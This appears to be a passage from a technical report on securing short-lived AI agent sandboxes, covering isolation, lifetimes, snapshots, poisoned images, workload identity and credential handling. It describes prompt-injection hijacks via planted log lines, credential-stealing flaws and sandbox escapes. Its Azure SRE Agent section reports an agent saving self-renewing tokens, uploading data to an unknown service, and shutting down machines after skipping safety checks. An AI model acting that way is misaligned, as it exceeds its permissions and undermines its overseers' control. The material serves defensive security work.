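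Anthropic's harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a command and getting text back. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can request a new sandbox. The harness is also disposable, because it writes each event to a session log stored elsewhere. A replacement harness can read the log and continue from the last event.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in cloud services, much as the shop's agent does. Microsoft concluded that safety checks should run outside the agent's environment, because the agent can read, change or shut down anything inside it. In an early test, the agent rebuilt a login procedure from the harness's source code. The harness now runs in a separate trusted runtime, and a narrow interface connects it to a microVM where the agent's code and tools run. In NIST's terms, Microsoft moved the policy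 enforcement point out of the agent's reach.

With this split, destroying the sandbox still removes the attacker's programs and files, but not the context, which the harness now holds. If the shop adopted this design, the planted log line would remain in the context after the control plane deleted the sandbox, and the model could follow it again in a new sandbox. Stopping the hijack would require ending the whole run or removing the line from the context.

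### From image to deletion

A sandbox begins as an image, a stored file system with an operating system, libraries and tools. Before using the image, the control plane should compute its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the image changes, and compare it with the digest of the approved version. Checking the image's name is not enough, because anyone with permission to upload images can usually point a tag in the name, such as "latest", at a different image. The sample code in AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, a guide to Amazon's service for hosting agents, requests an image by that tag.

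Some platforms assemble the image from layers. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. A single unit of the platform serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. Each container stacks a read-only operating system, the task's files and a set of tools beneath a writable layer that holds every change the agent makes. Deleting the writable layer removes those changes and leaves the original files untouched.

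The control plane then boots the sandbox or restores it from a snapshot, a saved copy of a running machine's memory and disk. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* describes how AWS Lambda MicroVMs, which Amazon launched in June 2026, builds an image from the customer's recipe, starts the application once and takes a snapshot. Every later instance resumes from that snapshot.

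*DeltaBox* (2026) uses a similar method within a task. It makes frozen copies of the agent's processes while the agent waits for the model to reply. To return to an earlier state, it kills the current process and starts a copy of a frozen one. This could also undo an intruder's changes if the operator knew which copy predated the intrusion.

Before the agent's code runs, the control plane attaches the agent's tools and network rules. For example, a DeepSeek request can allow downloads of Python packages but not JavaScript ones, and the platform filters each sandbox's traffic to match. The shop's sandbox needs to reach one server's logs and disk, so its rules should block every other address. Credentials are also added at this stage, or kept outside the sandbox with a proxy that adds them to approved requests.

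While an agent works, edited files, installed software and background services carry over from one command to the next. The agent needs this continuity for complicated tasks, but it also gives an intruder places to hide. Sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model. In DeepSeek's sample, about 90% of them used at most 5% of the processing capacity requested for them.

Results must leave the sandbox before the control plane deletes it, and harmful files can leave by the same route. *Sandlock* (2026) records an agent's file changes separately, lets the operator preview them, and commits or discards them on exit. *Tracekit Box* (2026) makes this choice for each file. The shop's agent produces only a report and a note, so its control plane could accept those and discard the rest.

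Finally, the control plane stops every process, including any the agent left running in the background, and releases the memory and disk. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* says that Amazon terminates the whole microVM and "sanitizes" its memory. Customers can't verify this because they can't inspect Amazon's machines.

Operators can easily leave a sandbox's disk behind by accident. Agent Sandbox, an extension to the open-source container system Kubernetes, deletes a sandbox's pod (its group of running containers) when the sandbox expires. By default, though, it keeps the sandbox's record and, according to the Kubernetes documentation, any disk volumes attached to that record. An operator who wants the disk deleted at expiry has to change the shutdown policy from "Retain" to "Delete".

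### What an escape has to cross

An attacker who escapes the sandbox onto the host machine is no longer limited by the sandbox's seventeen-minute lifetime, because the control plane does not plan to delete the host, which may run for months. The difficulty of escaping depends on what separates the agent's code from the host's kernel, the core of the operating system.

A container is a group of ordinary programs that the host's kernel isolates from other programs. All the containers on a machine share that kernel, so a single flaw in it can expose them all.

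gVisor puts another program, the Sentry, between the container and the host. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry intercepts the container's system calls, its requests to the operating system, and handles them itself. The Sentry can make only a restricted set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker who takes over the Sentry therefore still has to get through the Linux restrictions around it, and gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* notes that an escape usually requires chaining several exploits.

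An attacker who takes over a microVM's kernel controls the virtual machine but not the host. To reach the host, they must also break the virtual machine monitor, the host program that runs the microVM. Firecracker, Amazon's monitor, emulates only a few devices, which leaves less code to attack.

| Isolation | What the agent's code deals with | What an attacker must cross to reach the host | Examples |
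|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | A flaw in that kernel or a mistake in the container's configuration | Cloudflare Sandboxes |
| Container with gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, then the Linux restrictions around it | Google's GKE Agent Sandbox |
| MicroVM | Its own kernel | The virtual machine monitor, usually after taking over the microVM's kernel | AWS Lambda MicroVMs, Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions |

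The examples come from InfoQ's (2026) comparison of the large cloud providers. The ranking is based on how the systems are built, and there is less evidence on how often each barrier fails. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, calls its security argument "architectural" and leaves a comparison with the Mac's built-in sandbox to future research.

Operators can also combine barriers. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so an attacker who escapes a container can reach the other containers in that virtual machine but must also escape the virtual machine to reach the physical host. Overhead is the main reason not to use the strongest barrier everywhere. *Sandlock* argues that containers and microVMs are excessive for a single Python command that takes 50 milliseconds.

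AI models have already escaped from sandboxes, and *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026) discusses the criticism of OpenAI that followed one incident. Many attacks, however, do not require an escape. In the healthcare system that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor stops a hijacked agent from reading other containers' files, but it would not stop the agent from misusing records it has permission to read.

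### How long one sandbox serves

The shortest practical lifetime is a single tool call. Azure SRE Agent starts a new process for each call and, according to Microsoft, ends that process and any others it started when the call finishes or times out. The microVM containing those processes keeps running.

*TenonAgent* (2026) goes further and can destroy the sandbox itself between calls, to free memory. This works only under certain conditions:

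- The controller, outside the sandbox, holds the context and the record of progress.
- Each call runs as a new process and doesn't depend on a background server, open connection or interactive shell from an earlier call.
- Any files that later calls need are in designated folders, which survive.
- The current call and every process it started have ended, and the controller has recorded the results.

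If an agent starts a server that later steps need, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox running. This is reasonable when the goal is to save memory, but it weakens security because an intruder could prevent the sandbox's deletion by leaving a background process running. A version designed for security would delete the sandbox anyway and let the task fail.

A sandbox that lasts for a whole task is simpler, but tasks vary a lot in length. Huang and colleagues sampled 30,000 containers and 10,000 microVMs and found median lifetimes of 17.4 and 15.5 minutes. For both types, the longest-lived 1% ran for more than three hours. These sandboxes were used for training and evaluation, so customers' agents may behave differently. A single time limit long enough for 99% of those tasks would be more than ten times the median, and a hijacked agent on a typical task could keep its sandbox running for the full three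 hours. Separate limits for different kinds of task would give a hijacked agent much less extra time.

The end of a task is harder to define in a conversation, because the user may come back hours later and expect the agent to continue. Four documented systems handle this differently.

| System | What one instance serves | Idle limit | Maximum lifetime | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent | One agent, with a separate session for each conversation thread | None given | None given | Files, between calls in the same thread |
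| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime (microVMs) | One session | 15 minutes by default; 1 minute to 8 hours | 8 hours by default; can be as short as 1 minute | Nothing from memory or disk, unless the customer adds session storage |
| Kubernetes Agent Sandbox | One workload | None by default | None by default; the operator can set an end time | Disk volumes, after suspension or a retained expiry |
| Agyn | One conversation thread | 5 minutes by default | None given | A disk volume and the thread's history |

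In Azure, each tool call gets a new process, but Microsoft's *Security Overview* explains that Python and terminal tools reuse a session tied to the agent's name and the thread, so a script that an attacker plants during one call can still be there for the next. Microsoft's engineers write that the agent can install packages inside its microVM, but the company's product documentation rules out arbitrary installations. If the agent can install arbitrary packages, a malicious one could last as long as the session.

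In Agyn, an open-source platform, after an instance shuts down, the next message starts a new one. Benkovich and Valkov (2026) write in *Agyn* that the platform deletes the old instance's network identity and issues a new one, but reattaches the same disk and conversation history. An attacker would lose any running program and the old identity, but keep any files they had saved to the disk.

An AgentCore session also lasts longer than its microVM. If a user sends a message after the eight-hour limit, Amazon starts another microVM under the same session ID, which can also run for up to eight hours. By default, the new microVM starts with an empty memory and a clean disk, which is what a defender wants from a rebuild.

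Some customers found eight hours too short. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Amazon added a second option, which runs agents on ordinary cloud servers that can last up to 14 days. If one attack succeeds at a random time every 30 days, then by the exposure formula a server is compromised 0.6% of the time if it is replaced every eight hours and 20% of the time if it is replaced every 14 days.

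Running an agent in Agent Sandbox does not by itself make the agent ephemeral, because the sandbox has no time limit unless the operator sets one. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced it as a safer way to run code that agents generate, but the Kubernetes project describes it as suited to "a long-running container with a stable identity".

### What triggers destruction

The control plane can destroy an instance when the task ends, the instance goes idle, a timer runs out or a monitor detects something suspicious. Under the "assume breach" principle, the important question about each trigger is whether a compromised agent can stop it from firing.

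If a runtime is destroyed only when its task ends, a compromised agent can usually delay the destruction by never finishing. This trigger can also fail without an attacker. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox Shutdown Time* describes a clean-up countdown that begins once a sandbox's container has finished, but Kubernetes by default restarts a container whenever it exits, so the countdown never begins. The guide calls the leftovers "zombie sandboxes" and recommends turning restarts off for one-off jobs.

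Idle timers have a similar weakness. Agyn's agent reports every ten seconds that it is active, and an AgentCore agent can report that it is busy with background work. A hijacked agent could keep sending either signal and never count as idle. AgentCore's maximum-lifetime timer prevents this because it starts when Amazon creates the microVM and nothing can reset it. Termination can then take another 15 seconds, which is longer than the AI agent that attacked the AWS decoy needed to test its stolen credentials.

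An idle timer also gives little protection if it only suspends the instance. AWS Lambda MicroVMs can save an idle instance's memory and disk and resume it when the next request arrives, and an intruder's program would resume with it. Suspending a Kubernetes sandbox, by contrast, ends its running programs, although files on its volumes survive.

An anomaly trigger could end an intrusion much sooner than any timer, but it also gives an attacker a way to shut the service down. Suppose the shop's control plane deletes any sandbox that tries to contact a forbidden address. An attacker requests one web page, which plants a log line that leads the agent to try such an address. The control plane deletes the sandbox and starts another, where the agent reads the same line and triggers another deletion, so the payment server stays broken.

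Restart delays can make this worse. Agent Sandbox has an option to replace crashed pods automatically. To protect the rest of the system, it waits five seconds before replacing a pod and doubles the wait after each further crash, up to five minutes. The delay resets only after a replacement has run for ten minutes. An attacker who can crash each new pod soon after it starts could therefore keep the agent unavailable with only about twelve crashes an hour.

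The shop could avoid much of this by matching the response to the evidence. Blocking the forbidden connection prevents the harm, so one failed attempt need not end the task. If several agents in a row fail after reading the same log, the control plane should stop feeding them that log and alert an engineer. Deletion makes more sense when the monitor finds signs that the sandbox has changed, such as an unknown program running in it. Before deleting it, the control plane should save what investigators will need.

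### Warm instances that carry state over

Starting an instance takes time, so platforms often keep one running after a request and reuse it for the next. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) describes this practice for ordinary AWS Lambda functions, where one microVM serves many calls to the same function version. DeepSeek runs short tasks in reusable containers and follows each with what Huang and colleagues call "best-effort cleanup".

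Anything the clean-up misses remains in the container for the next task, such as a temporary file containing someone's data or a library that an intruder has altered. In that case, the lifetime that matters for security is the container's, however short the individual tasks are.

A tester can check whether state survives between tasks by planting markers. One task leaves a file, a background process and a recognisable value in memory, and a second task, running for a different user, looks for all three. If it finds any of them, the instance is carrying state over. Finding none is weaker evidence, since state may remain somewhere the test didn't check. The tester can also use the control plane's records to compare when an instance was created with when its task began. An instance created well before its task either served someone else first or was waiting in a warm pool.

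A warm pool is a set of instances that have started but not yet received work. They hold no data from earlier users, but they can be out of date. When an operator changes the template in Agent Sandbox, the waiting instances are either replaced or left in place, depending on the settings, but instances already in use are not replaced. AgentCore sessions also keep the code they started with, so a security fix may take up to eight hours to reach every microVM. Operators can find outdated instances by comparing the digest of each running instance's image with the currently approved one.

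### Snapshots that duplicate secrets

Restoring many instances from one snapshot gives all of them the same memory, including values that should be unique. Many programs generate random numbers by applying a fixed procedure to a secret seed. If the snapshot contains the seed, every instance can produce the same "random" numbers, and therefore the same session tokens and encryption keys. An attacker who controls one instance could work out the keys the others will generate. Rebuilding an instance from the snapshot doesn't help, because the replacement starts from the same seed.

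Encryption can fail even if the key stays secret. AES-GCM, a very common method, uses a number called a nonce that must never repeat under the same key. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* warns that two copies of a machine can end up using the same key and nonce, which breaks the encryption. Snapshots also write memory to storage, so a password meant to stay in memory only briefly may end up in a file. The paper proposes a Linux setting that lets programs mark sensitive memory to be erased before a snapshot.

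Virtual machines now have a standard way to detect copying. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a 128-bit random identifier that changes whenever someone clones a machine or restores it to an earlier state. Linux uses this signal to refresh its own random-number generator. But programs with separate generators may not detect the change, and FOSDEM's *#snapsafety*, a conference talk summary, warns that two copies can then produce identical streams of random numbers. AWS's *Working with snapshots* therefore tells developers to create secrets and identifiers after each instance starts. Amazon also supplies a version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, modified to be safe with snapshots.

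Restoring a snapshot might also bring back permissions withdrawn after it was taken. *Agent libOS* (2026) prevents this by rechecking permissions whenever it makes a new copy from a snapshot. It drops permissions that have expired, those an administrator has revoked, and those that allowed only a limited number of uses.

To test for duplication, an operator can start two instances from the same snapshot, send them identical requests and compare the tokens, keys and identifiers they create. Any match between values that should be unique is a fault. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* points to a quick way of finding instances with a common origin. Linux creates a boot ID when it starts, and all copies of one snapshot report the same ID unless the operator overrides it. To check whether secrets end up in stored snapshots, the operator can put a dummy password in memory, take a snapshot and search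 the file for it.

### Poisoned base images

A poisoned image does more damage when many sandboxes share it. During one week in early 2026, DeepSeek's platform layered 53,590 sets of task files on just two base images. Malicious code in either image could have reached a large share of the microVMs the platform started that week.

An attacker may be able to get malicious code into a stored image without breaking into the image store. DeepSeek has agents build many of its environments. An agent sets up a sandbox, and the platform saves the changes as the starting point for future sandboxes. If an attacker hijacked that agent, the saved environment could include the attacker's code. DeepSeek gives builders and later users separate accounts and removes leftover data before saving. These precautions are meant to keep answers from leaking to the models that will attempt the tasks, and Huang and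 colleagues don't report testing them against a malicious builder.

Checking the digest reveals whether someone altered an image after approval, but not whether the image was already malicious when a reviewer approved it. To catch the second case, a separate, trusted machine can rebuild the image from its source files and compare the two versions. An environment that an agent built interactively may have no recorded build steps to repeat, so a reviewer has to examine every file that differs from the base image.

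Checking files is not enough for snapshots, because a snapshot also preserves running programs. A malicious process that was active when Amazon's service took the snapshot would be active in every instance restored from it, even if its file was no longer on the disk. The operator can look for such a process by starting a new instance, giving it no work and recording its processes and network connections. An instance that contacts an unfamiliar address before receiving a task is suspicious, but this test would miss malware that waits for real work.

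## How does a zero-trust system admit a component that exists for minutes?

Even if the image is sound and the shop's new microVM starts clean, the agent inside it can't read the payment server's logs until a policy engine approves the request. The engine can judge an ordinary server by its owner, patch record and months of traffic, but this instance did not exist a minute ago, so the engine can judge the agent only by what the control plane can prove about it at startup.

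### What a short life does to NIST's seven tenets

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* sets out seven tenets, and a short lifetime affects them unevenly.

| Tenet | Effect of a short lifetime |
|---|---|
| 1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect | None |
| 2. Secure all communication, wherever on the network it comes from | None |
| 3. Grant access one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs | Helps, because the instance and its access can end together |
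| 4. Decide access by a dynamic policy, which may weigh the requester's behaviour | Strains it, because a new instance has no past behaviour |
| 5. Monitor the integrity and security of every asset | Mixed: each instance starts in a known state, but instances come and go between scans |
| 6. Authenticate and authorise before allowing access, and keep re-evaluating | None in principle, but many more checks to run |
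| 7. Collect as much information as possible about assets, networks and traffic | Strains it, because what is inside an instance disappears with it |

A short lifetime helps most with Tenet 3. A server that runs all year does many jobs and tends to collect the permissions for all of them, while an agent with one task should hold only the permissions for that task, and only until it finishes. Someone still has to enforce that limit, because an agent that runs for seventeen minutes with an administrator's key violates the tenet as badly as a server would. A short lifetime also supports "assume breach", the premise behind all seven tenets, because it ends compromises that nobody has noticed.

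Tenet 4 is harder to satisfy. A policy engine may score requesters partly on their history, so a payroll server gets a low score if it suddenly connects to the company's source code. Each instance of the shop's agent is too new to have a history. If the policy engine treats a missing history as suspicious, it will flag every agent, but if it ignores the missing history, an attacker's instance will pass as easily as a legitimate one.

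The shop could keep the history of an image, a model version and a set of instructions, and compare each new agent with earlier ones built the same way. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* seems to need something like this. It requires a unique, unchangeable identifier for each agent instance. It also has agents earn autonomy in four levels by demonstrating trustworthiness, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) explains. No seventeen-minute instance can climb those levels, so its record would have to pass to its successors. Even a record of a thousand honest runs would be weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it meets the planted log line, because its behaviour depends on what it reads.

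A company that scans its network once a day to meet tenet 5 has about a 1% chance of catching any particular seventeen-minute agent. The control plane's creation records make a better inventory. They can also reveal intruders, because an identity that is in use but matches no creation record probably belongs to one. Kurtz and Krawiecka put machine identities in companies at more than 80 for every human one. One unit of DeepSeek's platform serves 3 million sandboxes a day. If each needed its own identity, the issuer would have to produce about 35 a second.

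### From a new microVM to the first log line

A program that has just started needs a way to prove what it is. SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for workload identity, provides one without storing a password in the program's image. Every instance would share such a password, and it would work whether or not a task was under way. SPIRE is the reference implementation of SPIFFE. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe SPIFFE as the recommended standard for AI agents in companies.

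SPIRE has a central server that signs identities and a helper program on each machine. (SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", which has nothing to do with AI agents.) At the shop, one request would go like this:

1. The helper proves to the SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
2. The agent's runtime asks the helper for an identity. It sends no password. The helper asks the operating system about the program making the request, such as which user account and image it runs from, and compares the answers with rules the operator registered beforehand.
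3. If a rule matches, the runtime gets a private key and a short-lived certificate with its name on it. Any other service can verify the certificate using the SPIRE server's public key.
4. The runtime presents the certificate to a token service and asks for access. The token service consults the policy engine and returns a token that allows the runtime to read one server's logs and configuration for thirty minutes.
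5. The runtime sends the token to the policy enforcement point in front of the logs. The enforcement point checks the signature, the expiry time, the resource and the action, and then lets the request through.

A microVM complicates step 2 because it has its own kernel, so a helper on the host can't inspect the individual programs inside. The operator can put the helper in the microVM, but an intruder who takes over that kernel can then give the helper false information. Alternatively, the control plane can attest to the microVM as a whole, but then every program inside, including any code the model writes, shares one identity.

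The certificate should also identify the individual agent. If it gives only a role, such as "log reader", the policy engine can't distinguish between agents that share the role or cut off one without cutting off all of them. Cloud providers are still working on this. AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents at its annual conference, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

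### When the credentials outlive the agent

The control plane deletes the shop's microVM at 2:17, but the token works until 2:30 if nobody revokes it. The certificate may last longer. SPIRE's certificates are valid for an hour by default, so one issued at 2:00 expires at 3:00. An attacker who copied the certificate and its key at 2:06 could use them at 2:59 to request a new thirty-minute token and keep reading logs until 3:29, 72 minutes after the microVM was deleted.

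The control plane usually doesn't know how long a task will take, so it can't set a token to expire when the task ends. It is better to issue tokens that last about a minute and renew them only while the control plane confirms that the instance exists. A token then outlives its instance by about a minute at most. However, if the token service fails for longer than that, every agent in the company stops.

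Another approach ties the token to the instance's private key. The enforcement point requires the requester to sign something with that key, so a stolen token is useless alone. This works well against a thief who finds the token in a log file, but less well against someone running code in the sandbox, who can probably copy the key too, unless it is stored where the sandbox can't read it.

The control plane can also notify the enforcement point directly that the instance has gone, so that it refuses the token and closes any open connection. Otherwise, a connection approved at 2:16 could stay open for hours. The shop can set this up for its own logs, but it can't make an outside company's service act on the same message, so tokens for outside services depend mostly on their expiry times.

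### Does rotation protect a leaked key?

Companies often change their keys every ninety days to protect against leaks. Whether this works depends on how soon a thief uses a leaked key. The AI agent that attacked the AWS decoy tested the credentials it found there within ten seconds. But this is a single case in which the attacker got the credentials directly from a tool, and someone searching public code for forgotten keys may take much longer.

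If a key leaks at a random moment in its life, the chance that it expires before the thief first uses it equals the thief's delay divided by the key's lifetime. The table compares delays of ten seconds and one day.

| Lifetime of the key | Expires before use, ten-second delay | Expires before use, one-day delay | Time left for the ten-second thief, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.0001% | 1% | 45 days |
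| 1 day | 0.01% | 100% | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 0.3% | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 0.6% | 100% | 15 minutes |
| 1 minute | 17% | 100% | 25 seconds |

Rotating keys every ninety days doesn't stop a thief who uses a stolen key immediately, or one who finds it later in an old file or backup, where keys do turn up. An hourly key stops the second thief completely because it expires before it is found. But no lifetime that an agent could comfortably work with prevents the first thief from using the key at least once. A shorter lifetime only limits how long the thief can keep using it, and fifteen minutes is plenty for a program with its next fifty requests ready.

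Rotation also works only if the leak is a single event. If the agent's sandbox can always read the current key, an intruder in the sandbox gets each new key as it arrives.

### Temporary credentials in the sandbox

*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company BeyondTrust reported in September 2026. The flaw was in Amazon's software kit for AgentCore, in a helper that installs extra packages in the sandbox where an agent runs code. The helper did not check package names strictly enough, so a malicious name could make the sandbox run an attacker's commands. Those commands could read the temporary AWS credentials attached to the sandbox, so the attacker did not need to escape it.

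Customers were exposed only if they were using a vulnerable version, they had attached AWS permissions to the sandbox, and input that an attacker could influence reached the helper. The last condition is easier to meet with an agent than with ordinary software, because the name can come from a document or code repository that the agent reads.

AWS fixed the flaw in April, but the researcher, Sergio Garcia, got around the fix. A second fix followed in July, according to *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026). AWS (2026) advises customers who can't upgrade not to pass the helper any package name that comes from a model or an untrusted source. BeyondTrust goes further and advises attaching no AWS permissions to code that doesn't need them. It also warns that an attacker's requests could look like the application's normal activity in AWS's logs.

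The credentials in this case were already temporary, as most guidance recommends, and how much damage they could do depended on what they gave access to. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a second case from the following month, in which researchers at Zenity Labs obtained an AgentCore agent's AWS credentials by sending it a single chat message. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including source code, private conversations, memory and stored API keys.

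API keys are often long-lived, so an attacker who uses a temporary credential to read them may keep access after that credential expires. AWS made the initial step harder in February and narrowed the overly broad default permissions sometime between June and September, according to Zenity, but AWS does not consider the matter a vulnerability.

### Azure SRE Agent: four failures without an attacker

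Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent had credential problems even when nobody was attacking it. In August 2026, Microsoft described four failures that led it to redesign the system. Not all of them involved customers, since one happened in an early test and another involved a test image.

- The agent was preparing a code change when its short-lived GitHub token expired. It got a researcher to complete a new login, then saved the resulting tokens to its disk for reuse. One of them could obtain further tokens.
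- An alert included a screenshot, and the agent had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the image and read the text that came back. With a real screenshot, it could have sent a customer's data to an unknown company.
- During an investigation, the agent found a password or key that someone had left in a customer's code. It repeated the secret in its report and stored a copy in memory, along with a reminder not to use it. The secret was then in two places that nobody would think to check when changing keys.
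- The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead.

The first failure complicates the case for short-lived credentials, because the expiry triggered it. The agent still had work to do when its token was about to expire, so it replaced the token with one that could renew itself. Short-lived credentials therefore need a second control that stops the agent from getting new ones on its own.

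In Microsoft's design, the sandbox "can use credentials, but it can't possess them". When a tool in the sandbox tries to log in somewhere, it receives a handle, a meaningless string that stands in for the credential. The tool attaches the handle to its request, which must pass through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks that the tool call that requested the handle is still running, that the request matches the approved destination and operation, and that the handle hasn't been used before. If every check passes, the proxy swaps the handle for a short-lived real credential and sends the request on.

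A handle for sending changes to one code repository doesn't work for another repository in the same organisation, and it stops working once the request completes. Microsoft did not have to rewrite the tools, because they request credentials in the usual way. In the shop's case, an attacker in the sandbox at 2:06 would be able to copy only a string that is useless anywhere else, instead of a thirty-minute token.

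Handles prevent theft of the credential, but a hijacked agent can still request them and misuse its permissions. If the policy allows the agent to read customer records, for example, it can make a valid tool call, get a valid handle and read them.

Handles also deal with only one of the four failures, the GitHub login. Microsoft now blocks all network destinations that it hasn't approved, which would have stopped the image upload. It is also testing a filter that removes secrets from files and command results before the model reads them. The agent caused the shutdown by misusing permission it already had, not through stolen or leaked credentials. In production, the agent may read freely, needs a person's approval for every change and can't delete anything. Microsoft is building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is, so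 that people need to approve only the risky ones.

Microsoft acknowledges that the system still has security holes. It recently closed one that let the agent perform a blocked action through a different tool. The account includes no measurements, so readers cannot tell how many attacks the handles have stopped or how much delay the proxy adds.

### How much access does one task need?

Before a token can be limited to one task, someone has to decide what access the task needs. This is easy at the shop, because every agent that responds to this alert needs the same logs. It is harder for an office agent that takes requests in plain English. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tests an automatic method for making this decision.

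Noyan used 600 invented tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task has a label listing which of 15 permissions it needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Three filters then decide what an agent gets:

- A role limit removes permissions that the department never uses.
- A classifier reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. It is a small language model, RoBERTa-large, which Noyan trained on 500 of the tasks and tested on the other 100.
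- Fixed rules remove dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests in the same task, except where company policy allows them.

Noyan scored each permission from 1 to 3 points by risk, so an agent with all 15 has 31 points of exposure. From that total, role limits reduced average exposure by 27.9%, to 22.35 points, and adding the classifier brought the reduction to 84.4%, leaving 4.85 points. Few companies would give every agent every permission, so role limits alone are a more useful baseline. Compared with that baseline, adding the classifier reduced exposure by 78%.

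Noyan points out that the score gives credit for every permission removed, even if the task needed it, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In the test, 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable classifier should do this to fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that tasks need, averaged over the permission types. No setting of the classifier met both requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks at its standard setting, but its precision was only 0.842.

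A missing permission can keep a short-lived agent running much longer than its task requires. If a person has to approve the extra access and takes half an hour to answer, a seventeen-minute task takes forty-seven minutes, and the agent is idle and exposed while it waits. Alternatively, the control plane can destroy the instance and start again after the approval, but this loses the work already done.

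The fixed rules added nothing while the classifier was working. When Noyan removed the classifier to see what would happen if an attacker got past it, the rules cut exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments, where they also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. Exposure in the other three departments did not change. Noyan concludes that such rules should act only when an agent tries to use a forbidden combination, an approach the study did not test.

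All 600 tasks were harmless, so the experiment measures how much access would already be available to an attacker. It doesn't test whether an attacker could get the classifier to grant more. Agents like the shop's may resist such an attack, because the classifier would decide from the alert before the agent read any logs, so the planted line would come too late to widen the agent's access. If the alert quoted the log, though, the attacker's text would reach the classifier too.

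The list of permissions may matter more than the classifier. The permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the remaining unnecessary exposure, measured by risk. This single permission covers everything from office addresses to customers' medical records, so a better classifier can't separate them. Noyan suggests splitting it by how sensitive the data is.

### Attesting behaviour

Ordinary attestation covers code and hardware, and prompt injection changes neither. The shop's agent's evidence from 2:00 is still true after the attacker takes over at 2:06. Li and colleagues therefore designed AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers, to attest what an agent does.

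AEGIS gives each agent a profile listing the files, network addresses and tools its task permits it to use, how much data it may send, how long it may run and whether it may share data with other agents. An operator can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model infer it from the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job number so an attacker can't substitute a looser one. A monitor in each machine's kernel records when the agent opens files, connects to the network or starts programs. Once a second, the monitor sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, cuts off its access to files, suspends it, or kills it and revokes its credentials.

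This design suits short-lived agents because it checks them against their task instead of their history, so a new instance is no harder to check than one that has run for a year.

Li and colleagues built four attacks and ran each three times on a real machine. AEGIS detected all of them. The median delay was about half a second because the attacks began halfway through the one-second reporting interval. By the time AEGIS detected them, the agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. That is a negligible part of a scientific dataset, but enough to contain a password or a standing cloud key. Stopping the job after detection takes some additional time.

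The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor, but the kernel monitor added 28% to the running time in a worst-case test that only read files. A set of 42 harmless actions produced no false alarms.

Four attacks by the system's own designers are weak evidence for a general detection rate. In a separate controlled test, AEGIS caught only three of the four when Li and colleagues turned off an optional list of known injection patterns, and an attacker can write text that matches none of them. Apart from that list, detection is limited by the agent's profile. The profile must let the shop's agent send log lines to the model server, so an attacker who hides stolen data among them breaks no rule until the amount exceeds the agent's allowance.

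### The issuer becomes the target

Each of these designs keeps credentials, or the power to issue them, outside the agent's sandbox in a service that runs all the time. An attacker who controls the SPIRE server can sign identities for agents that never existed. One who controls the token service can grant access to anything it covers, and one who controls Microsoft's proxy can obtain real credentials for every tool. These services can't be as short-lived as the agents, because they have to be running whenever an agent starts or makes a request.

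Suppose attackers take over the shop's agents on average once every 30 days of running time. With a seventeen-minute lifetime, the exposure formula gives them control of the agents 0.02% of the time. Suppose the issuer is far better protected, so that an attack succeeds on average only once in ten years, and the shop rebuilds it every year. Attackers then control the issuer 4.8% of the time, about 250 times as much. These rates are invented, but the imbalance persists unless the issuer's protection improves roughly as much as the agents' lifetimes shrink.

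Some long-lived services that hold credentials have very little protection. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports on a scan of roughly 3,000 internet-facing copies of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway between applications and language models, in which 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login. The researchers also found a flaw that let someone with access to a gateway run code on its host with full control and then steal cloud credentials. LiteLLM does not issue identities, and the 9.6% figure covers only internet-facing copies. Still, limiting an agent's lifetime to a minute adds little security if the agent gets its access through a gateway like this.

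The operator can limit the damage by keeping the signing key in a hardware module. An intruder can then sign identities while in control of the server but can't take the key away. Using separate issuers for separate parts of the business also helps, because the issuer for log-reading agents can't sign for the payment system. The issuer's records show every identity it has signed, so an auditor can compare them with the control plane's list of instances. An attacker who controls both the issuer and the control plane can falsify both lists, so it is safer to store them where neither service can alter them.

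### What current guidance asks for

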